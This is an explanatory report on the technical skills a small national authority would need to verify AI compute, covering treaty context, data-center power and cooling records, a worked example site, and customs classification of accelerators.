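# Technical Skills a Small National Authority Needs to Verify AI Compute

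## What a small authority would be asked to verify

Verifying AI compute means checking claims about how many specialized AI chips a data center holds, who uses them, and how much computation went into a given model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification more generally as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. Interest in the subject comes from the possibility that governments may one day agree to limit AI development, since each would then want evidence that the others were complying. In most countries, the work of gathering that evidence building by building would probably fall to a small office where few people have ever worked in a data center.

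### Chips, data centers and training runs

An accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that AI models require, chiefly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's TPUs are the best known. The Nvidia H100, which researchers in this field use as a unit of measurement, can perform up to 989 trillion arithmetic operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. Operators usually buy accelerators in servers. A typical server is a metal case containing eight accelerators, ordinary processors, memory and network ports. Operators stack the servers in racks, connect them with fast cables and house them in a data center, a building designed to supply electricity and remove heat.

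A training run is the computation that produces a model or trains an existing one further. Software feeds batches of text or other data through the model and after each batch adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Thousands of accelerator chips may run this process together for weeks. The size of a run is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total for a large model has more than twenty zeros. Once training ends, the same chips can run the finished model for its users, which engineers call inference. Much of the difficulty in verification comes from this dual use, because proposed limits apply mainly to training.

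Governance proposals focus on tracking chips because officials can find them. An AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and has to be installed somewhere with a power supply, whereas data and algorithms are files that anyone can copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board bases its case on this difference. It argues that the most capable models need large amounts of computing power, that big installations are detectable, and that governments can count chips and withhold them. Few companies make these chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces roughly 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

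Inspectors could track chips or look for suspicious buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would do both but trust chip tracking more, because the chip supply chain is comparatively narrow and a covert data center may be hard to spot. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so no single building needs to look large enough to raise suspicion.

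### Between firms and an inspectorate

A national authority is the government office that would collect firms' declarations of the AI compute they have, check them, and answer for them to an international inspectorate. It would compare each declaration with records the firm did not write, visit the site, ask about any mismatches, and report a figure it is prepared to defend. Its officials would also accompany international inspectors on their visits. The authority could take on a further duty described by the UN board, under which developers would notify their host government before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power would check for that notice before granting access.

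Chemical and nuclear treaties already work this way. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to designate a national authority. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares what a state reports with what inspectors find and with other material, such as open sources. One of the state's reports is an itemized list of all the nuclear material at a facility. Krawec sketches a data center version, covering everything from chips to cooling systems, and rates its feasibility low because no central body has the power to demand one. Inspectors would also learn less from an inventory for AI, because an H100 can serve a hospital one week and a forbidden training run the next. They need to know how the chips are used as well as who has them.

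No AI treaty requires any of this work yet, and the agreements the US and China reached in 2026, as reported, would not require anyone to count chips. At talks in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American president rejected international rules and the Chinese president called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). They agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Two months earlier, they had agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents, which Wu (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026) counts among the modest results of a summit without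 major breakthroughs.

The case for preparing anyway is that verification takes years to develop. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data center computations today but probably could after five years of serious effort. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) draws a similar lesson from the Cold War, that states should build an incomplete system early, with legal powers and precedents in place, so that they can close its gaps quickly once politicians want to. The skills are also useful without a treaty, which matters because a finance minister in a small country might fairly object to scarce engineers spending years preparing for one that may never come. In the week of the Shenzhen talks, according to AsiaOne, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including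 those in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power. A country that hosts such a data center can expect questions about the center's customers.

### What the 2025 draft agreement would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out concrete duties in a draft treaty, article by article, with a commentary. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published it in November 2025. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress toward AI that far exceeds human abilities. They concede that the political will does not exist, and they describe their numbers as best guesses. No government has taken on anything so demanding, so the draft is a poor forecast, but it is useful for seeing how much national officials could be asked to do.

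The basic unit is the covered chip cluster, meaning any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work on a job together. Three eight-GPU servers in one building would qualify. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many universities and mid-sized firms but not hobbyists. The state would have the following obligations for every covered cluster.

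| Duty in the draft | Timing |
|---|---|
| Find each covered cluster and bring it into a declared facility | Within 120 days |
| Submit a register with location, chip type, quantity, network links and, where available, serial numbers | Within 120 days, then at least every 90 days |
| Announce any transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for approval | 14 days ahead |
| Count broken or surplus chips as working ones | Until the inspectorate has certified their destruction |
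| Accept on-site verification of how the chips are used | Continuously |

The inspectorate in this scheme is the Coalition Technical Body. It sits below an executive council whose initial members are the United States and China, each with a veto. Continuous on-site verification could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and operator statements about each job, with inspectors rerunning some of the jobs. If none of this gives enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off. The draft makes each state responsible for the chip duties but doesn't specify which office should carry them out. It requires a domestic agency only for a separate set of rules about AI research.

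National officials would matter most in finding smaller data centers. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues estimate that anyone can find a data center with 100,000 H100s and that intelligence services can probably locate one with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. For the smaller sites, they rely on domestic authorities, which can require reporting, obtain sales records, interview the technicians who build data centers, and call in the police if they suspect smuggling.

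A 16-chip threshold would soon become outdated, though. The same commentary cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a job that takes 8,000 accelerators today would take about 300 in three years. The draft tries to stop this decline by restricting research, which is much harder to police than a warehouse.

Scher and Thiergart say that the great majority of the verification approaches they review need years of development before they can be used, but that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. For example, a future accelerator might report its location by exchanging signed messages with servers around the world, though this scheme would fail if someone extracted the chip's secret key. An inspector can already count the chips on site and install cameras. The finding about physical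 access rests on a literature review and conversations with experts, because no inspectorate exists that could have tested it. Physical access would spare a small state from relying on cryptography it could never have developed, but it requires staff, and a small state has very few.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 2026) distinguishes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It adds that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Reading records, visiting sites and questioning operators fit best under oversight, where a national authority with a handful of staff can do some of the work itself. Its country would have to get technical proofs about a computation, or monitoring equipment built into the hardware, from abroad.

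### Honest states and doubtful ones

So far we have assumed that the government wants to know the truth. If a firm hides 200 servers from such a government, the authority can use its legal powers and compare the firm's account with records from customs, the electricity supplier and the firm's customers. But if the government owns the hidden servers, or has told its officials not to look for them, the authority's reports will prove nothing, however skilled its engineers are, because the officials who sign them answer to the government.

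A national authority can deal with dishonest firms, but it cannot vouch for its own state. Harack and colleagues call the party that examines the evidence the Verifier and the party that tries to show its compliance the Prover. The authority is a Verifier toward firms but part of the Prover toward the rest of the world. Scher and colleagues accept that a state could undermine its own search for chips, in which case they turn to foreign intelligence and to challenge inspections, which other states can demand at short notice. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) similarly distinguishes, among its ten methods, those that need little or no access to the suspected country from those that need its approval. Good national records still help a little when a government is under suspicion, because they give outsiders more figures to check against one another.

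Real cases will often be less clear than either of these. A government may be honest in general and still depend on one foreign investor whose data center is the largest project in the country. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail in China, notes that regulators there can lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold even national law. It also offers a partial answer from China's civil nuclear sector, where IAEA inspectors work alongside two national bodies. Neither body is independent of the ruling party, yet the technical checks work. A small authority under a nervous minister could also carry out working checks, provided that outsiders can see how it does so.

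Most of the literature was written with larger states in mind. Scher and Thiergart frame their work around how Washington and Beijing would check on each other, with a well-resourced state as the likely cheat, and they leave domestic regulation and weaker adversaries to later research. In September 2026 the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, made a case in *AI needs trust* for Australia as a supplier of verification, but Australia has more staff to draw on than a state that can spare only five officials.

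Some verification is easier for a small state because the likely cheat is a company, so easily gathered evidence is more useful. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings could reveal what chips are doing if a capable government wanted to disguise it, but a customer who rents a few racks does not control the building's meters. A country that makes no accelerators also has import paperwork for the ones it has, since they all come from abroad.

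Other tasks get harder, partly because the state has no satellites and little foreign intelligence. The commentary on the draft agreement cites American nuclear plants, each with two resident inspectors, as a precedent for permanent monitoring. At that ratio, five officials could fully staff only two data centers. Foreign ownership is another problem. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can escape some controls by renting capacity in another jurisdiction. A small host country may well be that jurisdiction, with the owner of the machines, their users and most of the contracts abroad.

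### The example site

All the worked examples use one invented data center in a small country. Its operator has declared 1,024 servers with eight H100s each, or 8,192 accelerators in total. A foreign company owns the hardware, and several tenants (customers who rent space, machines or computing time) use it.

The site is 512 times the size at which monitoring begins under the draft agreement, and its accelerators would have cost about $250 million at 2025 prices. Foreign intelligence services could probably locate a site of about 10,000 accelerators unaided, but this one is slightly smaller, so the national authority's work would matter. Mistakes would be serious because, on the draft's assumptions about speed, the whole site working together could pass the proposed ceiling for a training run in about a day and a half.

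The authority has four checks to make, each from a different set of records:

1. **Power and cooling.** Do the electricity that the site draws and the heat that it gives off fit 1,024 such servers?
2. **Imports and stock.** Does the number of accelerators that entered the country for this site agree with the declaration, and with what inspectors find in the racks?
3. **Users.** Which tenants use which machines, and who stands behind a tenant that is itself a reseller or a shell company?
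4. **Training.** If a tenant declares a training run of a certain size, could these machines have done it in the time stated, and does the declaration leave many accelerator-hours unexplained?

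## Reading a data center's power and cooling data

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which the building has to remove. An official can therefore check a site's electricity records against its cooling records. Some of these records give the power a site could use, and others give the power it did use. An official who compares a capacity figure with a usage figure will see a discrepancy where none exists or overlook a real one.

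Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, measured in kilowatts (kW) or megawatts (MW, 1,000 kilowatts). Energy is power added up over time, so a site that draws 10 MW for an hour uses 10 megawatt-hours. Utilities bill mostly for energy, while transformers, generators and chillers have power ratings. IT power is the part of a site's power that goes to the computers and their network, excluding cooling and other building loads.

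### What each record measures

An authority with ordinary inspection powers could ask the operator, the utility and the local permit office for these records.

| Record | What it gives | Kind of figure | Common trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and generator permits | Number and size of buildings and generators | Planned capacity | Plans change after approval |
| Substation ratings | Power that the grid connection can deliver | Installed capacity | Spare transformers, or neighbors on the same substation |
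| Cooling specifications | Heat that the equipment can remove | Installed capacity | Spare units |
| Utility meter readings | Energy that the utility delivered to the whole site | Actual use | Electricity generated on site is missing |
| Readings at the battery backup systems | Energy that reached the computers | Actual use | Some equipment may bypass the batteries |
| Building-management logs | Temperatures, water flows and fan speeds over time | Actual use | The operator's own software writes them |

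Permits are often the easiest records to get. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the capacity of AI data centers from public sources, says that data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators and that the application lists the number and size of the generators. Operators often install enough generator capacity to power the whole site at its peak. Some install much less, increasingly at the largest AI sites, so a low total capacity doesn't prove that a site is small.

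Operators also depart from their permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, where permits allowed 15 gas turbines but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and an image from October showed 12. Electricity from turbines like these never passes through the utility's meter, so an official who read only the utility bills would underestimate the site's power use.

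Data centers usually have more power and cooling equipment than they need, because operators buy spares. Engineers write N for the amount that normal operation requires, N+1 for that amount plus one spare unit, and 2N for twice that amount. A 2N site with two 20 MW transformers is built to draw 20 MW, but adding up the nameplate ratings gives 40 MW.

Only the meters and the logs show actual use. It tends to be well below capacity: Epoch AI puts average consumption at typically 60 to 80 percent, because of idle time and maintenance. The logs come from the software that runs the chillers, pumps and fans, and an official can use them to work out how much heat is leaving the building in its cooling water:

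> Heat (kW) = water flow (liters per second) × temperature rise (°C) × 4.19

A cooling loop that carries 100 liters of water a second and warms by 10 degrees Celsius removes about 4.2 MW of heat. If the electricity meters for the same rooms show only 3 MW, either a sensor is faulty or the rooms have a supply that the meters don't cover, and both possibilities are worth a visit.

### From chips to megawatts and back

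Epoch AI has published formulas for going in both directions. If the number of chips is known, the calculation is short:

> IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

Server power per chip is the rated power of a whole server divided by the number of accelerators in it. An eight-H100 server rated at 10.2 kW gives 1.275 kW per chip, nearly twice the 0.7 kW rating of the chip alone, because the rest of the server also draws power. The factor of 1.14 accounts for the power used by the network switches, storage and management computers around the servers. Epoch AI based it on expert advice and on Nvidia's design for a newer machine, the GB200 NVL72.

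An official can check that factor against NVIDIA's (2023) planning guide for clusters of H100 servers, which lists the power of every component in a cluster of 127 servers. The servers make up 89.83 percent of the total, which implies a factor of 1.11. That is within 3 percent of Epoch AI's figure, so it makes little difference which one the official uses.

The same formula can be rearranged to give the number of chips from a known IT power, but it is then difficult to know which type of chip the site uses. When the type is undisclosed, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. A national authority can ask to see a server to identify the chip directly.

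An analyst who has no chip count can start from the cooling equipment instead:

> IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
>
> Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from features visible in satellite images, such as the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. It fitted the relationships between these features and capacity to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling plant must remove along with the heat from the computers.

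Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a facility's total energy use divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.3, the facility uses another 0.3 units of energy on cooling and the rest of the building for every unit its IT equipment uses. Peak PUE is the same ratio calculated from power capacities, and it tends to be slightly higher than the yearly average because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud firms and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence. Google's data centers had an average PUE of 1.09 over 2025. A site with 21 MW of facility power has 17.5 MW for its computers at a peak PUE of 1.2, but only 15 MW at 1.4.

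Even a measured PUE depends on what the operator counts as IT power. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* that Nvidia's own H100 servers contain 12 fan modules. These fans cool the server, but a meter on the server or rack includes their electricity in IT power.

The cooling method worked well for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. Satellite images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which Epoch AI's model estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit listed the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 15,000 British thermal units per hour, or 4,396 watts.

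> 144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons
>
> 48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The model was off by about 0.6 percent. Engineers use a smaller ton for chillers, equal to 12,000 British thermal units per hour. An official who applied it here would get 169 MW instead of 211.7 MW and might wrongly accuse the operator. The 211.7 MW is also a capacity for removing heat, so estimating IT power still requires dividing by the cooling overhead.

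### How far the estimates miss

Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a chip count, the cooling model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of that value. This range probably understates the model's error, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the reference data after finding larger errors at first. Its further analysis suggests that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value.

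The factor of 1.4 is the more useful number for an official. If the estimate is 12 MW, the true figure could be anywhere from 8.6 to 16.8 MW, and one estimate in five will be further off than that. An official can therefore use cooling equipment to detect a site that is three times its declared size, but not one that is a tenth larger than declared. Based on manufacturers' specifications, errors could even reach a factor of two, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, although Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

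The worst error Epoch AI describes came from misidentifying cooling equipment. Its analysts first estimated the capacity of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts (1,500 MW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and had therefore used the wrong model. The arithmetic was correct, and someone who knew only the formula would have had no reason to doubt the result.

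The standard Amazon Web Services data center has no obvious cooling fans outside to count, but it can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own accelerators. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover these buildings. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as operators pack more power into the same space, but a small country could easily have an older building of this kind.

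The best remedy is to collect several independent estimates. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total power, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. It settled on 147 MW, though the estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, with the highest 37 percent above the lowest.

### What images can add

The Federation of American Scientists' guide describes how a data center's power and cooling equipment looks in overhead images. Substations usually appear as gray lots with transformers and steel frames, but in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates they may be indoors. Backup generators are thin rectangles in regular rows and have no fans. Cooling towers stand in clusters and have large round openings on top, while air-cooled chillers are boxes with a grid of small fans. Most of these features are visible in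 images where each pixel covers 50 centimeters of ground, but an analyst needs 30 centimeters or better to see the small fans. Recent images of that quality cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each.

The guide finds images better suited to tracking construction than to watching a finished site. On April 21, 2025, the data center company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures", but an authority that relied on press releases would still have had the wrong date for when the site could start drawing power.

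Small sites are harder to detect. The guide deals mainly with data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW and warns that smaller ones may be in ordinary commercial buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, say that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW but might miss smaller ones. They equate 10 MW with roughly 10,000 H100s, or 1 kW each. By Epoch AI's formula, 10,000 H100s in standard servers would need 14.5 MW of IT power, before cooling. The example site therefore exceeds the 10 MW threshold even though it has only 8,192 accelerators. Anyone who quotes a threshold in megawatts should specify whether it covers IT equipment alone or the whole facility, including cooling.

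Thermal cameras record heat instead of reflected sunlight. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a data center has started operating. Satellites are beginning to offer similar images. SatVu, a commercial imaging company, launched its HotSat-2 satellite on March 30, 2026. Its resolution of up to 3.5 meters would likely show the heat of individual buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' guide leaves thermal imagery to future research, so an official would be wiser to use thermal images to check whether a building is running than to estimate its load.

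A national authority can do without much of this because it can send someone to inspect the roof. Images taken before the roof was built are still useful. The guide suggests that an analyst may be able to estimate from pictures of the foundations how many rows of racks the finished hall will have. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a related check, borrowed from the IAEA, in which inspectors verify a building's design to make sure it has no hidden rooms for an undeclared cluster. An official with the approved plans, a few construction images and a tape measure could do a modest version of this check in a day.

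### What access to the meters changes

An authority that can read a data center's meters can measure how much of the site's capacity is in use and how much of its power goes to cooling, which an outside analyst has to guess. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) already requires data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report once a year. Operators must measure total energy where it enters the site, on every supply line, and record the output of backup generators separately. They measure IT energy at the uninterruptible power supplies, the battery systems that feed the computers. Dividing total energy by IT energy gives a measured PUE to use in place of the assumed 1.2 or 1.4.

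Operators must also keep a record of their measurement points and devices for at least ten years. An inspector should read that record before the meter readings, because a meter does not measure power carried by a cable that bypasses it.

The "installed information technology power demand" on the EU form is especially useful for checking a hardware declaration. It is the sum of the nominal power of all the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms. It doesn't change with how hard the machines work, so an official can compare it directly with a declared number of servers. But the operator supplies the figure, and if it can't determine it, the regulation lets it report the maximum load that the building could support, which doesn't show how many servers are there.

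EU governments can see the figures for each site on their territory, but the public sees only totals and averages. The regulation requires governments to keep site-level figures confidential, and the figures are collected to rate energy performance. An authority that wanted to use them to check AI hardware would probably need a separate legal basis.

The coverage is also poor. About 770 data centers, some 36 percent of those eligible, took part in the first round, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. In Dutch data that Uptime Institute (2025) examined, 27 percent of the facilities, with 48 percent of the reported floor space, gave no figures for total and IT energy. An AI authority would also need a threshold below 500 kW, which by Epoch AI's formula is enough for about 43 H100 servers, or 344 accelerators.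 The draft agreement of 2025 starts at 16 accelerators.

The EU is still adding to these rules. In September 2026 it published the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). The scheme would again cover sites above 500 kW and lead to the first public labels in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). A proposal for minimum performance standards should follow in the second quarter of 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). None of these rules requires anyone to count accelerators, but a small country outside the EU could still copy the definitions and metering points and save months of drafting.

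### The example site

The official starts with the data sheet for the 1,024 declared servers. Nvidia's guide gives a maximum of 10.2 kW per server. The foreign owner isn't one of the largest cloud firms, so the default peak PUE is 1.4.

> Servers: 1,024 × 10.2 kW = 10.4 MW
>
> IT power: 10.4 MW × 1.14 = 11.9 MW
>
> Facility power at peak: 11.9 MW × 1.4 = 16.7 MW

The official can now check whether the building fits the declaration. The grid connection should be able to deliver about 16.7 MW after allowing for spare transformers, and the cooling plant should be able to remove somewhat more than 11.9 MW of heat. A 40 MW connection would need an explanation, though it might be an innocent one, such as a planned second hall.

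The official next checks the electricity bills. Running at full capacity all year, the site would use about 146 gigawatt-hours (146,000 megawatt-hours). At the usual 60 to 80 percent of capacity, it would use between 88 and 117 gigawatt-hours. A total of 40 gigawatt-hours would suggest that many of the servers are switched off, idle or somewhere else. A total of 160 would be more than the declared equipment could use at a PUE of 1.4, so the official would have to find out whether the cooling is unusually wasteful or the building contains more equipment than the operator declared.

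Smaller discrepancies are much harder to see, because servers rarely draw their rated power. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured an eight-H100 server while it trained image and language models. The highest observed draw was about 8.4 kW, 18 percent below the rating, even with the chips almost fully busy. Newkirk and colleagues combined these measurements with published data from a cloud provider, including jobs that ran on many servers. Even intensive training averaged no more than 76 percent of the rating, or about 7.8 kW. Estimates based on rated power were wrong by 27 to 37 percent. Their own model, which predicts power from the amount of computation, was still off by about 11 percent on average.

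Nvidia's guide, by contrast, tells planners to expect 10.2 kW continuously, which is sensible because they must never run out of power. An inspector who used this figure would greatly overestimate the expected electricity use and could mistake a site with extra servers for one that matched its declaration.

Suppose that the building actually holds 1,100 servers, 76 more than the operator declared.

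| | 1,024 servers | 1,100 servers |
|---|---|---|
| IT power at the rated maximum | 11.9 MW | 12.8 MW |
| Facility power at the rated maximum | 16.7 MW | 17.9 MW |
| IT power at 76 percent of the rating | 9.0 MW | 9.7 MW |

The extra servers add at most about 0.9 MW of IT power, an increase of 7 percent, which is less than the best model's average error. A site with 1,100 servers running at 71 percent of their rating draws as much power as one with 1,024 servers running at 76 percent, so officials could not tell from the total power which site they were inspecting. With every server training hard, the site would need around 1,350 servers to exceed the 11.9 MW of IT power that the declaration allows.

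Averaging over many servers has limited benefit because hundreds of them may be working on the same job, and an error about that job's power draw then applies to all of them. If the servers did unrelated work, high and low readings would partly cancel out.

More detailed readings help an inspector find undeclared servers more than a more careful formula does. Nvidia's guide recommends four H100 servers per rack, so the example site's declared servers would fill 256 racks, and 76 undeclared servers would fill another 19. If the operator meters each rack, the inspector can compare the list of racks that draw power with the declared floor plan. Nineteen extra racks are much easier to notice there than an extra 0.9 MW in the site's total. The installed IT power reported on the EU energy form could also help. If filled in honestly, the form would show 12.8 MW instead of 11.9 MW, and the employee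 who fills it in may not be the one who wrote the hardware declaration. If neither source reveals the extra servers, the inspector has to count the racks in person.

### What load curves show

A load curve is a record of power over time. Utility meters often store one reading every 15 or 30 minutes, which is enough to show when a site grew, how steady its load is and when it stands idle. If the example site's load rose by 1 MW one weekend in March and stayed there, the official would want to know why. The site might have added a batch of servers, or a tenant might have started using machines that were already there.

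Such a slow curve gives little information about the type of work, because a long training run and a busy service that answers users' questions can both keep a site near a constant load. Faster readings reveal more, because during training thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for this rhythm. When the operator did not try to disguise the work, the detector recognized at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms 1 percent of the time. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, so the measurements behind Newkirk and colleagues' study, taken every five minutes at one site and about every two seconds at another, would have been too slow.

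The detector has only worked on simulated power data so far. In the simulation, one job used nine-tenths of the building's power, while the example site has several tenants. The detector responds to the rhythm of the power use, so other work with a similar cycle also sets it off. A positive result would be a good reason to ask a tenant for its job records, but it would not prove that the tenant had trained a model.

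The curves also don't establish how much computation took place. Using measurements from an older Nvidia chip, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone set only a loose limit on undeclared computing, but that the limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can also re-run the declared work.

### The engineering background

This work first needs an electrical engineer who can read a single-line diagram, the drawing that shows every supply, transformer, switch and meter on a site. The engineer has to establish which circuits each meter covers and whether any power reaches the computers without being metered. Errors in routine details can distort the data. Large meters, for instance, measure a scaled-down current and multiply it back up, so entering the wrong multiplier makes every reading wrong by the same factor.

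Reading the cooling data requires a mechanical engineer with experience of refrigeration or large buildings, who can tell a condenser from a cooling tower and knows how weather affects their performance. Engineers from an electricity utility, a hospital or a cold-storage company would have much of this background. None of this work requires knowing how to train a model, so a small state may find this the easiest of the four checks to staff. Nvidia's guide is written for readers who know networks as well as power, space and cooling, though, because a change in one affects the others. For example, if a hall can't supply enough power to each rack, the operator has to spread the servers over more racks, which requires longer network cables.

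A spreadsheet is enough for every calculation above, but the person using it must carry the error ranges through to the result and report "between 7 and 10 MW" when that is what the evidence supports. Interpreting satellite images is a separate skill. The Federation of American Scientists' guide, written by an imagery analyst with years of professional experience, warns that newcomers may find this skill a barrier, so a small authority would do better to hire an outside analyst when it needs one.

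An engineer with energy auditing experience will know most of the equipment and arithmetic. But auditors usually work for clients who want accurate figures, so as an inspector, the engineer would have to learn to check that meter seals are intact, take readings in person, and compare them with the utility's records before relying on the operator's.

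## Building a record of accelerators from customs data

If a country makes no accelerators, every one it has should have a customs record from when it was imported. Shipping documents also list servers individually, so they can reveal a surplus too small to show up in power readings. But customs offices collect these documents to charge duty and compile trade statistics, so an official has to work out separately how many accelerators each shipment contained.

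### What a customs entry records

When goods arrive, the carrier gives customs a manifest, which lists the cargo and its recipients. The importer or a customs broker then files an entry, the declaration customs uses to assess duty, and supports it with an invoice, a packing list and a transport document. Customs software scores each entry for risk. Officers check the papers or open the crates for some shipments and release the rest.

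| Field on the entry | How it helps | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| HS code | Narrows the search to a few types of goods | Ordinary computers have the same codes |
| Quantity and unit | Gives the number of items | An item can be a card, a server or a full rack |
| Value | Gives a price per item | Importers can understate it |
| Weight | Shows whether the items could be complete servers | May include packaging |
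| Consignee (the named recipient) | Links shipments to a site or an owner | May be a freight forwarder |
| Free-text description | Sometimes names the model | The importer chooses the words |

The code comes from the Harmonized System (HS), a classification of goods that the World Customs Organization maintains and nearly every country uses. The first six digits mean the same thing everywhere, and each country can add more.

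Customs often accepts the importer's tariff code without checking it. In *Atlas Power LLC v. United States*, Judge Wang (2026) describes four shipments of Nvidia cards that entered the US in October and November 2021. The entries became final automatically in August 2022, under the code the importer had chosen. Customs has even less reason to check the code when the duty is zero.

### Why the codes don't single out accelerators

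No six-digit code in the current edition of the HS covers only AI accelerators. Importers who are unsure which code applies can ask customs for a ruling, and customs has classified AI hardware under several codes in these rulings.

In *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack under 8471.50, the code for processing units. The rack has 18 trays of four GPUs each, but a single tray shipped alone has the same code, as do many servers with no GPUs.

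AI hardware can also be imported as a part. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022) classifies an accelerator chassis from SambaNova, an American AI chip company. A working chassis would have qualified as a computer unit, but this one was imported without its memory and interface cards and couldn't run, so the agency classified it under 8473.30, for computer parts and accessories. The agency had to reissue the ruling because the first version misstated how many accelerator units the chassis contained on entry. An official could still count either two accelerators or none from the corrected text, because it lists two units among the chassis's components but then states that the chassis will receive its two units after importation.

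American officials haven't always agreed on which code applies. The cards in Wang's case were for mining cryptocurrency, but Nvidia built them around the GA100, the chip design behind its A100 accelerator. Customs had accepted 8473.30, but government lawyers then argued in court for 8543.90, a leftover category for parts of electrical machines. Wang kept the cards under 8473.30 because they do nothing until someone plugs them into a computer.

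A British ruling adds another code to the search. *Information for ruling 600012079* (2024), issued by HMRC, the UK's tax and customs authority, puts a two-socket rack server under 8471.90, a category for machines that the other codes don't cover. The server is meant for ordinary jobs such as web hosting, but an importer could easily use the same code for an AI server with a similar written description. An official who searched only the two American codes would miss that shipment.

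The US could not rely on the codes alone when it imposed a 25 percent duty on certain advanced chips by proclamation in January 2026 (Federal Register, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, 2026). U.S. Customs and Border Protection's guidance to importers (*Cargo Systems Messaging Service*) lists 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, but the duty applies only to goods that also meet a technical test. A product can meet the test through a component inside it, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. Importers report covered goods under an additional number, 9903.79.01, which makes the goods much easier to find in the data.

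A small country could get a similar marker by adding national digits to the existing codes. Countries already do this for ordinary goods. For example, USITC's *List of committee changes for January 1 2026 and February 1 2026* shows the US splitting one mushroom code into "certified organic" and "other". An accelerator code would be most useful if importers also had to enter the number of accelerators as a second quantity. It would save work on honest shipments but would do little about false declarations.

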